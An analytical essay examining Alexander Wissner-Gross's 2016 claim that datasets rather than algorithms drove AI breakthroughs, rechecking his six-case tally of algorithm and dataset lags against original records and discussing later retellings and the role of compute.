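# Alexander Wissner-Gross's claim that datasets, not algorithms, drove AI breakthroughs

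## The essay, its tally and its later use

Alexander Wissner-Gross is an American physicist, computer scientist and entrepreneur with a doctorate in physics from Harvard. In 2016 he answered the annual question on Edge, a website that published short essays by scientists and writers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes that year's question in *Edging in*: "What do you consider the most interesting recent [scientific] news? What makes it important?" Wissner-Gross replied with *Datasets Over Algorithms*, six paragraphs on why AI had taken so long to arrive. His argument depends on the difference between an algorithm, the general method a system uses to learn or search, and a dataset, a collection of examples that a system learns from or consults. He hardly mentions a third ingredient, compute, which is the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

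### Six advances and their dates

Wissner-Gross wrote that datasets "might be the key limiting factor" on the way to human-level AI. He began with a forecast from 1967, when, by his account, two founders of the field expected computer vision to take a summer. Almost fifty years later, software was only just approaching human performance. To explain the delay, he reviewed the timing of the most publicized AI advances of the previous thirty years. The dates suggested to him an explanation he called provocative, that perhaps the algorithms for many breakthroughs had already existed but good training data had not.

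Wissner-Gross's evidence is a tally of six advances. For each, he named one key algorithm and one key dataset and gave the age of both at the time of the advance. These ages are the algorithm lag and the dataset lag.

The algorithms do different jobs. A hidden Markov model infers a hidden sequence, such as the words a speaker said, from an observed one, such as the recorded sound. NegaScout searches the tree of moves and countermoves in a game and skips branches that cannot change the choice of move. Statistical machine translation uses large bodies of text to estimate which English sentence is the most likely translation of a foreign one. A mixture of experts weights and combines the answers of several specialised models. A convolutional neural network applies the same small filters to every part of an image, and Q-learning estimates by trial and error how much reward each action will eventually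 bring.

Wissner-Gross gave years for the advances and ages for the ingredients. The years in brackets come from subtracting one from the other.

| Advance | Year | Key algorithm | Algorithm lag (years) | Key dataset | Dataset lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | Hidden Markov model (1984) | 10 | Spoken *Wall Street Journal* articles and other texts (1991) | 3 |
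| IBM's Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | NegaScout (1983) | 14 | "The Extended Book", 700,000 grandmaster games (1991) | 6 |
| Google's Arabic- and Chinese-to-English translation | 2005 | Statistical machine translation (1988) | 17 | 1.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Google's web and news pages (2005) | 0 |
| IBM's Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | Mixture of experts (1991) | 20 | 8.6 million documents from Wikipedia, Project Gutenberg and similar sources (2010) | 1 |
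| Google's GoogLeNet classifies objects at near-human level | 2014 | Convolutional neural network (1989) | 25 | ImageNet, about 1.5 million labelled images (2010) | 4 |
| Google DeepMind's software matches humans at 29 Atari games | 2015 | Q-learning (1992) | 23 | Arcade Learning Environment, over fifty games (2013) | 2 |
| **Sum** | | | **109** | | **16** |
| **Mean** | | | **18.2** | | **2.7** |

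The ratio of the sums is 109 to 16, or 6.8. Wissner-Gross rounded the means to "about eighteen years" and "less than three years" and wrote that the second was "about six times faster", which matches 18 divided by 3. The gap does not depend on any single case. The medians are 18.5 and 2.5 years, and in every row the algorithm is older than the dataset, by seven years for speech and by 21 for GoogLeNet and Atari. The ratio varies much more than the gap. It is 2.3 for Deep Blue, 20 for Watson, and undefined for the translation system, whose dataset lag is zero. Few of the individual cases have a ratio close to six.

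In the Edge text, Wissner-Gross wrote that five of the six systems, all except Deep Blue, used "a variant" of the older algorithm. His tally counts from the first publication of the general method, so it leaves out the work that went into each variant. He did not argue for this rule for choosing which version of an algorithm or dataset counts as its start. Checking whether he described the six systems correctly requires the original records.

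### What Wissner-Gross drew from the dates

Wissner-Gross was careful about the first step, writing that the averages were "suggesting that datasets might have been limiting factors in the advances." Put more strongly, data might have been the bottleneck, so that the advances would have come earlier if the datasets had. Whether a difference in lags can establish this is a separate question.

Based on the tally, Wissner-Gross proposed that key algorithms may often be latent, sitting in the published literature for years until someone has a large, clean dataset to try them on. In his account, engineers then tune the algorithms to the available hardware. This is where compute enters the hypothesis, though the tally doesn't record it.

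Wissner-Gross blamed incentives for the two decades in which useful algorithms lay neglected, and called the problem "a tragedy of the research commons". A commons is a resource that everybody uses and nobody has much reason to look after, and shared datasets fit the description. He wrote that attention, funding and promotion had historically gone more with algorithmic advances than with dataset advances. This is probably the least surprising claim in the essay, but he gave no figures for it.

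Wissner-Gross makes everything after that conditional with the words "If correct". His main recommendation was to prioritize cultivating high-quality training datasets, which "might allow an order-of-magnitude speedup in AI breakthroughs" over purely algorithmic advances. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, which is generous even by his own numbers. The phrase also shifts the discussion from how old the algorithms and datasets were at the time of a breakthrough to how quickly breakthroughs follow one another.

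Wissner-Gross thought the algorithms and hardware might already exist for machines that, within a few years, would write long creative works at a human level, complete standardized human examinations, or even pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Only the matching dataset of writing, examinations or conversations would be missing. He was predicting what the methods of 2016 could do with the right data, which is a stronger claim than predicting that machines would soon do these things.

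He gave one sentence to "AI friendliness", the problem of making sure that AI systems act in people's interest. He described working on friendly datasets, rather than friendly algorithms, as "a potentially simpler approach". He seems to mean that choosing what a system learns from could be easier than designing a learning method that is safe whatever it learns from. He did not say how one would recognise a friendly dataset. He ended by recalling the last "AI winter", when the field lost funding and interest, and suggested that new datasets, with research communities around them, could be essential to sustaining the field's recovery since then.

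### How others retold it

The legal-research blog beSpacific reproduced the essay's opening and its closing sentence word for word. The excerpt included every "might" and "perhaps" but left out the six cases.

Most later uses of the tally seem to rely on *Datasets Over Algorithms*, a summary by Quanto, a pseudonymous blogger on algorithmic trading. The data-science site KDnuggets reposted it in May 2016. Quanto put the six milestones, which Wissner-Gross had listed in prose, into a table and kept most of his hedges ("evidence that suggests", "If true"). But Wissner-Gross had used the phrase "potentially simpler approach" about making AI friendly, and Quanto used it as a general reason to work on datasets. This turned a tentative remark about safety into advice on how to make progress. Quanto ended by wondering whether trading systems might also benefit from new datasets.

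John Snow Labs, a company that supplies healthcare data, dropped Wissner-Gross's hedges in its post *Datasets VS Algorithms*. The writer reported that he "found" data to be the key limiting factor, and that a high-quality dataset "can cause a breakthrough in the field of AI six times faster". The writer also gave the number of Atari games as 19 instead of 29, and made the hidden Markov model of 1984 18 years older than a breakthrough of 1994 by using the average lag instead of the actual 10 years. The post claims "the same time ratios" for all the Google and IBM projects, but the ages of their algorithms and datasets range from 14 and 6 years to 17 and 0. The post has no value as evidence about AI, but it is useful as an example of how the essay was misreported, because its worst error, "six times faster", can be traced to Wissner-Gross's own use of "faster" for a difference in age.

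Scholarly citations by name appear to be few. One is in *Navigating the unseen peril* (Maertens, Brykman and colleagues, 2024), an article on the security of medical images, which calls the essay "a 2016 study" and cites it to show that data matter as much as algorithms. The article gives 18 years as the average time "between key algorithmic advances", but Wissner-Gross had measured the time from an algorithm to the advance that used it. It also omits Wissner-Gross's "perhaps" when it concludes that "AI breakthroughs were constrained not by algorithmic advances" but by the supply of good data. Its own point, that hospitals need large, accurately labelled image collections, does not depend on the tally.

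Wissner-Gross has broadened the claim at least once. In a 2020 *Forbes* article, Ron Schmelzer reported him as arguing that progress depends on suitable training datasets and training environments as well as on algorithms and computing power. A training environment is a program, such as a game emulator, in which a system produces its own experience by acting. Adding environments corrects the original list, where Wissner-Gross had entered one such program, the Arcade Learning Environment, as a dataset. The claim that progress depends on more than algorithms is also milder than "datasets over algorithms".

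By 2026 he was founder and chief scientist of the company Physical Superintelligence. That February, he and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis published "Solve Everything", a 92-page plan for reaching material abundance by 2035. In a column for the Daily Friend, Steven Boykey Sidley listed the plan's targets, which include doubling the healthy human lifespan and solving fundamental physics, but did not mention the argument about datasets.

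### The same idea without the citation

Many people have argued something similar without mentioning Wissner-Gross, so the idea's wide spread cannot be credited to his six cases, though some of these people may have read him.

The largest such current is data-centric AI, the practice of improving a system by improving its data while leaving the model largely fixed. In a retrospective for the Stanford AI Lab, members of Stanford's Hazy Research group date their own part in it to about 2016, the year of the Edge essay. They toured universities and companies with the deliberately provocative message that models were becoming commodities and that training data would drive progress. They had noticed that teams would rather write a new model than look hard at their problem and how their data expressed it. They estimate that, on benchmarks after 2017, better ways of feeding data to machines added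 roughly ten points of accuracy, while changes to the models added a few tenths of a point. The group calls its account a "biased retrospective" and gives no breakdown of the estimate, which also depends on what counts as data work. Their examples are augmentation, which makes altered copies of training examples, and weak supervision, which uses rules to produce cheap but noisy labels. Both are methods, so someone with the opposite sympathies could classify them as algorithms.

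A similar argument appeared early on in medical imaging. In *Medical Image Data and Datasets in the Era of Machine Learning*, Kohli, Summers and Geis (2017) report that everyone working on machine learning for medical images at a September 2016 conference felt "data starved". They draw a contrast with ImageNet, which had 14 million categorized photographs (the full collection, which includes GoogLeNet's training set). Most public medical image datasets held tens or hundreds of cases, and datasets with more than 5,000 well-annotated cases were rare. Their reference list does not include the essay.

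The movement got its name and its definitions later. Zha, Bhat and colleagues survey the field in *Data-centric Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They quote Andrew Ng, one of its main promoters, who defines it as "systematically engineering the data" that goes into an AI system. Ng also ran a competition in which entrants could change only the dataset. Zha and colleagues sort the work into three jobs: building training data, designing the data used to test or prompt a finished model, and maintaining data over time. They distinguish "data-centric" from "data-driven", which they use for development that is guided by data but still concentrates on the model.

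In their introduction, Zha and colleagues make a claim very close to Wissner-Gross's, though he does not appear among their 298 references. They write that many major breakthroughs happen only once researchers have access to the right training data. Their examples are ImageNet for AlexNet, the 2012 network that made deep learning famous, and annotated protein sequences for the protein-structure system AlphaFold. They also write that GPT-3 made only minor changes to the architecture of GPT-2, another OpenAI language model, and that the effort went into a much larger and better dataset. GPT-3 is weak evidence for the importance of data, because it also had more than a hundred times as many weights (the adjustable numbers inside a network) as GPT-2 and used far more compute. Zha and colleagues describe work on models and work on data as complementary, each improving the other, and are not trying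 to play down algorithms.

Data-centric AI is mostly advice to people building a system that their time is better spent on the labels than on the network. Wissner-Gross made a historical claim about why breakthroughs came when they did, and one can accept either the advice or the claim while rejecting the other.

Jack Morris made the historical claim again in 2025, with newer cases, in an essay that Freethink reprinted as *There are no new ideas in AI — only new datasets*. Morris counts four breakthroughs on the way to current language models and matches each with a source of data. Deep neural networks took off in 2012 with AlexNet, which was trained on ImageNet. The transformer, a network design that Google proposed in 2017, made it possible to train on the text of the web. Reinforcement learning from human feedback added people's judgements of which answers are good. Morris dates it to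 OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022, though Paul Christiano and colleagues had published the core method in 2017. Reasoning models, starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, learn from "verifiers", programs such as calculators and compilers that can check an answer. Morris argues that the underlying methods are old. He traces the training objective of language models to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s and the relevant kind of reinforcement learning to 1992.

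Morris goes further than Wissner-Gross by asking what would have happened otherwise. He suggests that without AlexNet, another architecture might have handled ImageNet, and that without transformers, an older type of network might have handled text from the web. He cites researchers who spent about a year adjusting a rival architecture in hundreds of ways until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. From this he infers that there is an upper limit on what any model can learn from a given dataset. The experiment is suggestive, but it compared two modern designs, one of them tuned for a year, so it provides little evidence of how a network from 1992 would have done with the same text.

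Morris also writes that AlexNet "unlocked" ImageNet and that transformers "unlocked" the web. If so, the data were already there and the new method made them usable, which is nearly the reverse of Wissner-Gross's picture of old algorithms waiting for data. In the Freethink text, Morris himself says that the new element each time was the first use of a data source at scale. The lag between algorithm and breakthrough also depends heavily on which algorithm is dated, since the first GPT model came one year after the transformer but about seventy years after Shannon's work.

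Andrew Trask and his co-author Strahm base a policy proposal on this argument in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* (2025), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. They write that each major leap in AI came with a dramatic increase in available data, and their list of examples is longer than Morris's. It includes word2vec, a 2013 method for representing words as lists of numbers; DeepMind's use of Atari and Go to generate game data; and generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces examples and a second tries to tell them from real ones. They grant that algorithms and chips are crucial. But the largest training set on record was about 180 terabytes, while the world has digitized about 180 zettabytes, mostly in private hands. That is a billion times as much, although the title says a million. They want the US government to fund systems that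 let owners decide which of an AI's predictions their data may support, which would give hospitals and companies a reason to share.

Several items on the IFP list are algorithms. Trask and Strahm count word2vec and the transformer as data advances because each let researchers train on more text. That may well be the right way to see why the two mattered. But it makes the thesis very hard to disprove, since almost any algorithm that succeeds at scale will have let someone use more data and would therefore count as a data advance.

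Yuksel and Yilmazer (2025) draw on Trask in their review, *Data-Driven Breakthroughs and Future Directions in AI Infrastructure*, and reach the same conclusion. They use a rule of thumb in which capability is roughly the number of samples multiplied by data efficiency, meaning how much an algorithm gets out of each sample. Doubling either factor doubles the product, so the formula itself does not favour data over algorithms. They favour data because they think it can grow fastest. They estimate that the supply of researchers might grow by 10% a year and the throughput of graphics chips by a factor of two to four a year, whereas data could grow by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over five to ten years. They think a thousandfold rise in compute is unlikely in the short term, but doubling every year for ten years or quadrupling every year for five gives a factor of 1,024, so on their own numbers compute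 keeps pace with data.

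## The six cases checked against the original records

Wissner-Gross cited no papers for his six cases, but the people who built and tested the systems published extensively. Their records support most of his dates to within a few years. His descriptions of the events are less accurate. Machines did not reach human-level recognition of spontaneous speech in 1994, and Google collected the 1.8 trillion tokens after the translation result he attributes to them.

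### Speech, 1994

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*, by Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, gives the results of a comparison that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran in late 1993. The best system had an error rate of 11.7% on *Wall Street Journal* sentences read aloud. NIST also tested spontaneous speech, using sentences that ten journalists made up in the newspaper's style. The research company BBN, the only entrant in that test, had an error rate of 19.1%. Its standard system had an error rate of 24.7% on the spontaneous sentences and 14.2% on read text. Error rates on read speech were falling quickly. According to *The US ARPA Speech Recognition Evaluations*, a page from the Cambridge University group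 (CUED) with the best system of 1994, that system had an error rate of 7% with no limit on vocabulary.

People still recognised speech much better than machines did. Van Leeuwen, van den Berg and Steeneken (1995) tested native listeners and three recognisers on 80 *Wall Street Journal* sentences in *Human benchmarks for speaker independent large vocabulary recognition performance*. The listeners got 2.6% of words wrong and the machines 12.6%. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, adds that a fourth system, built for American speakers, got 5.2% of words wrong on the American half of the sentences, about twice the human rate.

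That was read speech. On Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone conversations, Lippmann gives an error rate of 43% for a high-performance recogniser and 4% for human transcribers. He also reports an experiment in which Mitch Weintraub had people hold a conversation and then read the transcript aloud. The words were the same, but the machine's error rate fell from 52.6% on the conversation to 28.8% on the reading. Much of the difficulty therefore came from how people talk when they are not reading.

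The most charitable reading of Wissner-Gross's claim relies on a different test from the 1993 round, in which people asked an air-travel database spontaneous questions. The best system got only 3.3% of words wrong, but the task was narrow and used its own recordings, and the NIST report gives no human score for it.

The dataset Wissner-Gross named fits the claim poorly. Paul and Baker explain in *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus* that most speakers read newspaper paragraphs from a prompt, because this was the cheap way to record a lot of speech, and that only small amounts were unprompted. They also list the US defence research agency's goals for 1994, which included spontaneous continuous speech. The tally's "1994" may have begun as this target, and somebody may later have mistaken it for an achievement.

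Paul and Baker do agree with Wissner-Gross about the importance of data, though. They wrote in 1992 that most systems suffered from "data-starvation", and they expected even their planned 400 hours of recordings to be too few. Lippmann instead concluded that machines needed better models of the sounds themselves, which would be an improvement in algorithms. His evidence was that people misheard only 2% of the words in nonsense sentences, where context is little help, while the best recogniser got 17% wrong on a 1,000-word task when it had no grammar to use.

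Speech researchers also used shared recordings to measure progress. TIMIT, an earlier collection of about five hours of read sentences, first came out in December 1988, according to *Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning. Charles Wayne, the programme manager behind it, wanted common tests so that sponsors could see whether the work they funded was improving. Researchers who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. Using a dataset this way speeds up work on algorithms, but a tally with separate columns for datasets and algorithms doesn't show that effect.

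Wissner-Gross's date for the algorithm, 1984, is about a decade late. Leonard Baum and colleagues worked out the mathematics of hidden Markov models in the late 1960s, and James Baker at Carnegie Mellon and Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM were applying them to speech by the mid-1970s. Wissner-Gross may have had a later variant in mind, but he did not say which.

Serious claims of human parity on conversational speech came only in October 2016, after the essay, when Microsoft researchers measured error rates of about 5.9% on Switchboard for both their system and professional transcribers. In 2017 an IBM team reported lower error rates for both its system (5.5%) and human transcribers (5.1%), and concluded that parity was still some way off. Microsoft's *Humans versus machines* (2017) nevertheless described both companies' systems as on a par with people.

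Differences this small may be due more to the reference transcripts than to the systems being tested. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, corrected the transcripts, changed the scoring method, and found that even ordinary commercial systems could achieve word error rates below 5%. If 2016 is the right year for the milestone, the recordings were already over a decade old. Switchboard dates from 1992, and Fisher, the larger collection of telephone calls that supplied most of the training speech, dates from 2004.

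### Deep Blue, 1997

"The Extended Book" was a table that IBM's team computed from its database of 700,000 grandmaster games, not the name of the database. For every position in roughly the first thirty moves, the table scored each move that grandmasters had tried, based on how often and how recently they had played it, how strong the players were, and how they had fared. During a game, Deep Blue used these scores to adjust its search with small bonuses and penalties of at most half a pawn. When the evidence for a move was overwhelming, it played the move without searching.

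Wissner-Gross's date comes from the team's introduction of this technique in 1991, but the games had been accumulating for decades. His entry in the dataset column therefore gives the date of a method for using data, and would fit about as well in the algorithm column.

The extended book helped Deep Blue in both matches. In one game of the 1996 match, a configuration error left Deep Blue without its ordinary opening book, a hand-made list of a few thousand positions, and the extended book alone kept it on known lines until move 13. In the second game of the 1997 match, which Deep Blue won in 45 moves, the hand-made book supplied the first nine moves. The extended book supplied the next eight and added small bonuses to two more. Kasparov then left the recorded lines, and Deep Blue played on without help from either book. The team also tried tuning Deep Blue's evaluation of positions to predict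 grandmasters' moves, which gave them some guidance.

The rest of Deep Blue was search. In 2002, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu described its 480 special-purpose chess chips, which together examined an average of about 126 million positions a second during the 1997 match. The chips evaluated positions using about 8,000 features, and people had set most of the features' values by hand. The search combined a NegaScout-type method with the team's own rules for looking deeper at critical positions. NegaScout is a refinement of alpha-beta pruning, an idea from the 1950s.

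The steady improvement of chess programs also makes it hard to see 1997 as the moment when a missing dataset arrived. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that programs had gained around fifty points a year on the Elo scale, the standard rating of playing strength, for four decades, and that progress was smooth from the 1960s until about 2008. Her estimates are very noisy but consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain. Deep Blue was unusual hardware and may not have followed the trend. Still, "key dataset" fits this case least well of the six.

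### Google's translations, 2005

"Breakthrough performance" is a fair description of Google's 2005 entry in NIST's machine translation evaluation, which came first in both Arabic-to-English and Chinese-to-English. NIST scored entries with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with human translations. Google scored about 0.51 for Arabic and 0.35 for Chinese, compared with 0.47 and 0.31 for the runners-up.

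Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google described the corpus in a 2007 paper on very large language models for translation. They had collected about 31 billion tokens of news pages over several years, up to December 2005. They collected the general web text, the source of the 1.8 trillion figure, in January 2006. NIST had published its results in August 2005. Google surely had a lot of web and news text by then, so the essay is right about the kind of data involved, but this particular collection cannot have helped. Its dataset lag, which Wissner-Gross put at zero, is slightly negative.

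The web text was also only one of two kinds of data that a statistical translation system of that time needed. The system learned which phrases correspond from parallel texts, such as United Nations documents that exist in several languages. The 1.8 trillion tokens are English-only text, which it used to learn which candidate translations read like English. Wissner-Gross left out the parallel texts, without which the system could not have translated anything.

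Wissner-Gross's date of 1988 is sound for the general method, since Peter Brown and colleagues at IBM presented statistical translation that year. IBM's early models translated largely word by word, whereas the systems of 2005 translated whole phrases. Franz Och, who led Google's effort, and others had developed the phrase-based approach between about 1999 and 2003. Och's 2003 procedure for tuning a system directly to the evaluation score was newer than most of the field's data.

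### Watson, 2011

Mixture of experts was a minor part of Watson, so calling the whole system "a variant" of the 1991 algorithm is somewhat misleading. In their 2010 overview of the project, David Ferrucci and colleagues at IBM describe a pipeline of more than a hundred techniques for analysing a clue, finding sources, proposing answers and scoring the evidence for each. Near the end, a trained component combines the scores into one confidence estimate. They write that mixture of experts (1991) and stacked generalization (1992) motivated that component's design.

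The 8.6 million documents give a narrow picture of what Watson consulted. Ferrucci and colleagues list newswire, dictionaries and reference works alongside encyclopedias and literature, and their software added passages from the web. IBM's publicity gave a figure of 200 million pages. More importantly, Watson looked things up in these documents but learned how much to trust each kind of evidence from some 25,000 old *Jeopardy!* clues with known answers, which the tally omits.

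Wissner-Gross dated the documents by their last update, in 2010. Wikipedia opened in 2001 and Project Gutenberg in 1971. A date later than 2001 is defensible, because the early Wikipedia was far too small for a system to win a quiz show with it, but the English edition already had over a million articles in 2006. Around the start of the project, IBM adapted its existing question-answering system to *Jeopardy!*, and the system got about 13% of clues right when it had to answer all of them. IBM spent the next four years mostly on methods and engineering, including spreading the work over more than 2,500 processor cores so that an answer took seconds instead of two hours. An updated Wikipedia presumably helped, but the IBM papers don't suggest that the team had been waiting for it.

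### GoogLeNet, 2014

ImageNet is the name of both a database and an annual competition. The full database first appeared in 2009, with about 5,000 categories averaging 600 images each, according to *Datasets*. The competition began in 2010, with 1,000 categories and images drawn from the database. Wissner-Gross's date of 2010 is correct for the competition but a year late for the database. His figure of 1.5 million images is a little high, since Google had about 1.2 million for training.

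Convolutional networks are older than Wissner-Gross's date of 1989 if one counts Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron of 1980, which had the layered structure but not the training method that Yann LeCun and colleagues used in 1989. The choice of GoogLeNet as the milestone is more questionable, because the big jump came two years earlier, when AlexNet cut the competition's error rate to 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. GoogLeNet brought it down to 6.7%. An answer counts as an error when the correct label is not among the system's five guesses.

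The organisers used the same training images for the classification task from 2012 to 2014, so better networks, better training and more compute must account for the whole improvement between those two results. GoogLeNet's contribution was the Inception module, which applies filters of several sizes side by side and merges the results. It let Christian Szegedy and colleagues build a 22-layer network with a twelfth of AlexNet's adjustable weights. The story of an old algorithm meeting a new dataset works quite well for AlexNet, but not for the step from AlexNet to near-human performance.

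"Near-human" is a fair description, but it is based on a small sample. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues, who ran the competition, had one person practise on the categories and then label 1,500 test images. This person's error rate was 5.1%, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second person, who had practised less, labelled 258 images with an error rate of 12%. Many of the categories are dog breeds, which favours whoever has had time to study them.

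### Atari, 2015

Volodymyr Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind tested their system, the deep Q-network, on 49 games. They put scores on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester, after about two hours of practice on each game, is 100. They counted 75 or more as comparable to a human, and the system reached that on 29 games. "Human parity" therefore overstates the result on some of the 29 and greatly understates it on others, such as *Breakout*, where the system scored over ten times as much as the tester. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a player must do many things right before earning any points, it scored about zero.

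The Arcade Learning Environment, which Marc Bellemare and colleagues published in 2013, is a training environment, so it is miscategorized in the dataset column. It connects the learning system to an emulator, a program that imitates the old Atari console. The system receives the screen image and the score, chooses a joystick action, and gets the next screen in return, so its data change as its play improves. DeepMind trained its system on 50 million frames per game, about 38 days of continuous play. Anyone with the emulator and enough compute could have produced another 50 million.

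Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his 1989 doctoral thesis. Wissner-Gross dates it to 1992, when Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that the method converges. But plain Q-learning tends to be unstable with a large neural network, and the DeepMind team's two fixes mattered a great deal. The team stored past experience and trained the network on random samples of it, a technique Long-Ji Lin had proposed in the early 1990s. They also computed the learning targets with an older copy of the network that was updated only occasionally. When Mnih and colleagues removed both fixes, the score on *Breakout* fell from about 317 to about 3, even though the same emulator supplied the experience.

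DeepMind had shown a first version on seven games in December 2013, only months after the Arcade Learning Environment appeared in a journal. This timing is the best support for Wissner-Gross in the Atari case, if "dataset" can mean "training environment". A convenient, shared set of games seems to have drawn work to the problem quickly.

### Alternative dates

The table lists Wissner-Gross's dates beside other defensible dates. For algorithms, the earlier alternatives mark the first form of the idea, and the later ones mark the variant the builders used.

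| Advance | Algorithm, his date | Defensible alternatives | Dataset, his date | Defensible alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, 1994 (for conversation, 2016 or later) | Hidden Markov model, 1984 | Late 1960s (mathematics); mid-1970s (use in speech) | Spoken *Wall Street Journal*, 1991 | 1988 (TIMIT); 1992 (*Wall Street Journal* design paper; Switchboard); 2004 (Fisher) |
| Deep Blue, 1997 | NegaScout, 1983 | 1950s (alpha-beta pruning); late 1980s (the team's selective search) | Grandmaster games, 1991 | Decades earlier (the games themselves) |
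| Google translation, 2005 | Statistical translation, 1988 | 1999–2003 (phrase-based systems and their tuning) | Web and news text, 2005 | January 2006 (the 1.8 trillion tokens) |
| Watson, 2011 | Mixture of experts, 1991 | 1992 (stacked generalization); 2007–2010 (IBM's own pipeline) | Wikipedia and other texts, 2010 | 1971 (Project Gutenberg); 2001 (Wikipedia's launch); 2006 (a million English articles) |
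| GoogLeNet, 2014 (or AlexNet, 2012) | Convolutional network, 1989 | 1980 (neocognitron); 2012 (AlexNet); 2014 (Inception) | ImageNet, 2010 | 2009 (full database) |
| Atari, 2015 (first version 2013) | Q-learning, 1992 | 1989 (Watkins's thesis); 2013 (deep Q-network) | Arcade Learning Environment, 2013 | None as a dataset; 2013 as a training environment |

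## Whether the difference in years shows that data was the bottleneck

Even if every date in the tally were correct, Wissner-Gross would need an argument to get from the ages of the algorithms and datasets to the cause of the delay. The Edge text leaves most of it implicit, but he seems to reason that each advance needed both an algorithm and a dataset, and that the algorithm had been in print for years without the advance happening. On this reasoning, the dataset was what had been missing, because the advance followed within about three years of its appearance.

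This argument has some merit, because an advance that needs several ingredients cannot come before the last of them. If the algorithm dates from 1989 and the dataset from 2010, publishing the algorithm in 1979 would not have brought the advance forward, but releasing the dataset in 2000 might have. The last ingredient to arrive is therefore the most likely bottleneck. How much time would have been saved if it had arrived earlier depends on which ingredient was second to last.

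The algorithm also came before the dataset in all six cases. If each were equally likely to come first, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 64, which would normally count as decent evidence of a pattern.

But the figure of 1 in 64 assumes that the advances are a random sample and that Wissner-Gross had no choice about which algorithm and dataset to name for each. In fact he picked both the advances and the algorithm and dataset for each, and he did not list any advances that he had left out. Suppose every advance had two defensible key algorithms and two defensible key datasets, with their dates in random order. An author could then find an algorithm older than a dataset unless both datasets came before both algorithms, which happens one time in six. The chance of finding the pattern in all six advances would be (5/6)⁶, or about one in three, rather than 1 in 64. Wissner-Gross may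 not have gone looking for the pattern like this.

### The choice of cases and dates

All six cases are successes, and the tally omits datasets that led nowhere or waited decades for a good system. That selection is defensible if the question is what held back the advances that did happen. But Wissner-Gross also recommended putting datasets first, and judging that advice requires knowing how often a new dataset leads to an advance. The Switchboard telephone recordings were 24 years old when Microsoft claimed human parity on them in 2016. A tally that started from datasets would probably contain many such long waits.

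Wissner-Gross also dated algorithms by a general ancestor but datasets by a specific, recent version. He dated GoogLeNet's algorithm to 1989, although its builders designed the network in 2014, and dated Watson's documents by their last update. The best reply is that the general idea is the hard part, and that researchers work out the variants once they have data that justifies the effort. The ImageNet competition gives this some support, since it clearly drew people into designing better image networks. But the reply fits less well with the suggestion that key algorithms are already finished in the literature. Of DeepMind's two fixes for Q-learning on Atari, one dated from the early 1990s and the other was new.

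A dataset made for a task will be recent when the breakthrough comes, whether or not data was the bottleneck. People label a million photographs when they think a computer may soon be able to learn from them, so a new dataset can be a sign that success is already close. Wissner-Gross could answer that the advance still had to wait for the dataset, which someone bolder could have made sooner. ImageNet might have been made a few years sooner, but hardly twenty, because it depended on recent developments. Hwang (2018) notes in *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* that its images became available through the growth of the consumer web, and that workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, assembled the dataset. Mechanical Turk opened in 2005.

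Some teams gathered the data themselves. Google collected its own text for translation, and IBM computed the extended book from its database of games. Gathering data was then part of building the system, so the dataset lag would be short whatever the bottleneck was. Google may still have beaten its rivals in 2005 because it had crawled the web and they hadn't, but that wouldn't explain why nobody had won in 1995.

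### Compute and the speed of progress

The tally leaves out computing power, which also arrived late. Hwang argues that even if the data had been available earlier, neural networks would have lacked the computing power to reach their later performance. He reports that the number of transistors on a chip rose from 37 million in 2000 to 2.3 billion in 2009, a factor of about 60. Researchers had also found that graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many calculations in parallel, suited neural networks well.

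AlexNet's builders trained it for five to six days on two graphics cards, a model released in November 2010, a year after the full ImageNet database. If the bottleneck is most likely the ingredient that arrived last, the cards are a better candidate than the images. The gap is larger for Deep Blue, because IBM built a new generation of chess chips for the 1997 match, when the extended book was already six years old.

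Compute is easy to leave out of a list like this because chips improve a little every year, and no publication date marks when they become good enough. Wissner-Gross might say that compute is a dull explanation because it improves for everyone, whereas a dataset exists only if somebody decides to make it. That is a fair reason to fund datasets, but he would be conceding that, historically, data was not the only thing missing.

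Even if data had been the only bottleneck, a lag ratio of six would not mean sixfold progress. If all six datasets had come out three years earlier, the advances would at best have come three years earlier too, and the first and last would still have been 21 years apart.

A much more generous calculation assumes that every dataset came out in the same year as its algorithm, and that the builders then took as long to reach each advance as they really did. The six advances would have fallen between 1987 (speech) and 1994 (Atari), taking seven years instead of 21. That is a threefold speedup, but it requires Watson to win *Jeopardy!* in 1992, nine years before Wikipedia opened, and GoogLeNet to train on the computers of 1993. Wissner-Gross's "order-of-magnitude speedup" was about the future, and it could still be right if there are many good unused algorithms and people build datasets for all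 of them at once, but his tally cannot show how many such algorithms there are.

### The effect of four different dates

Changing four of the twelve dates lowers the ratio of the mean algorithm lag to the mean dataset lag from 6.8 to about 2.4. GoogLeNet's algorithm could be dated to its own design in 2014, the Atari algorithm to the deep Q-network of 2013, Watson's text to the launch of Wikipedia in 2001, and ImageNet to the full database of 2009. The algorithm lags would then total 63 years instead of 109, and the dataset lags 26 instead of 16, giving means of 10.5 and 4.3 years. GoogLeNet's dataset would also be older than its algorithm, and Atari's dataset and algorithm would date from the same year.

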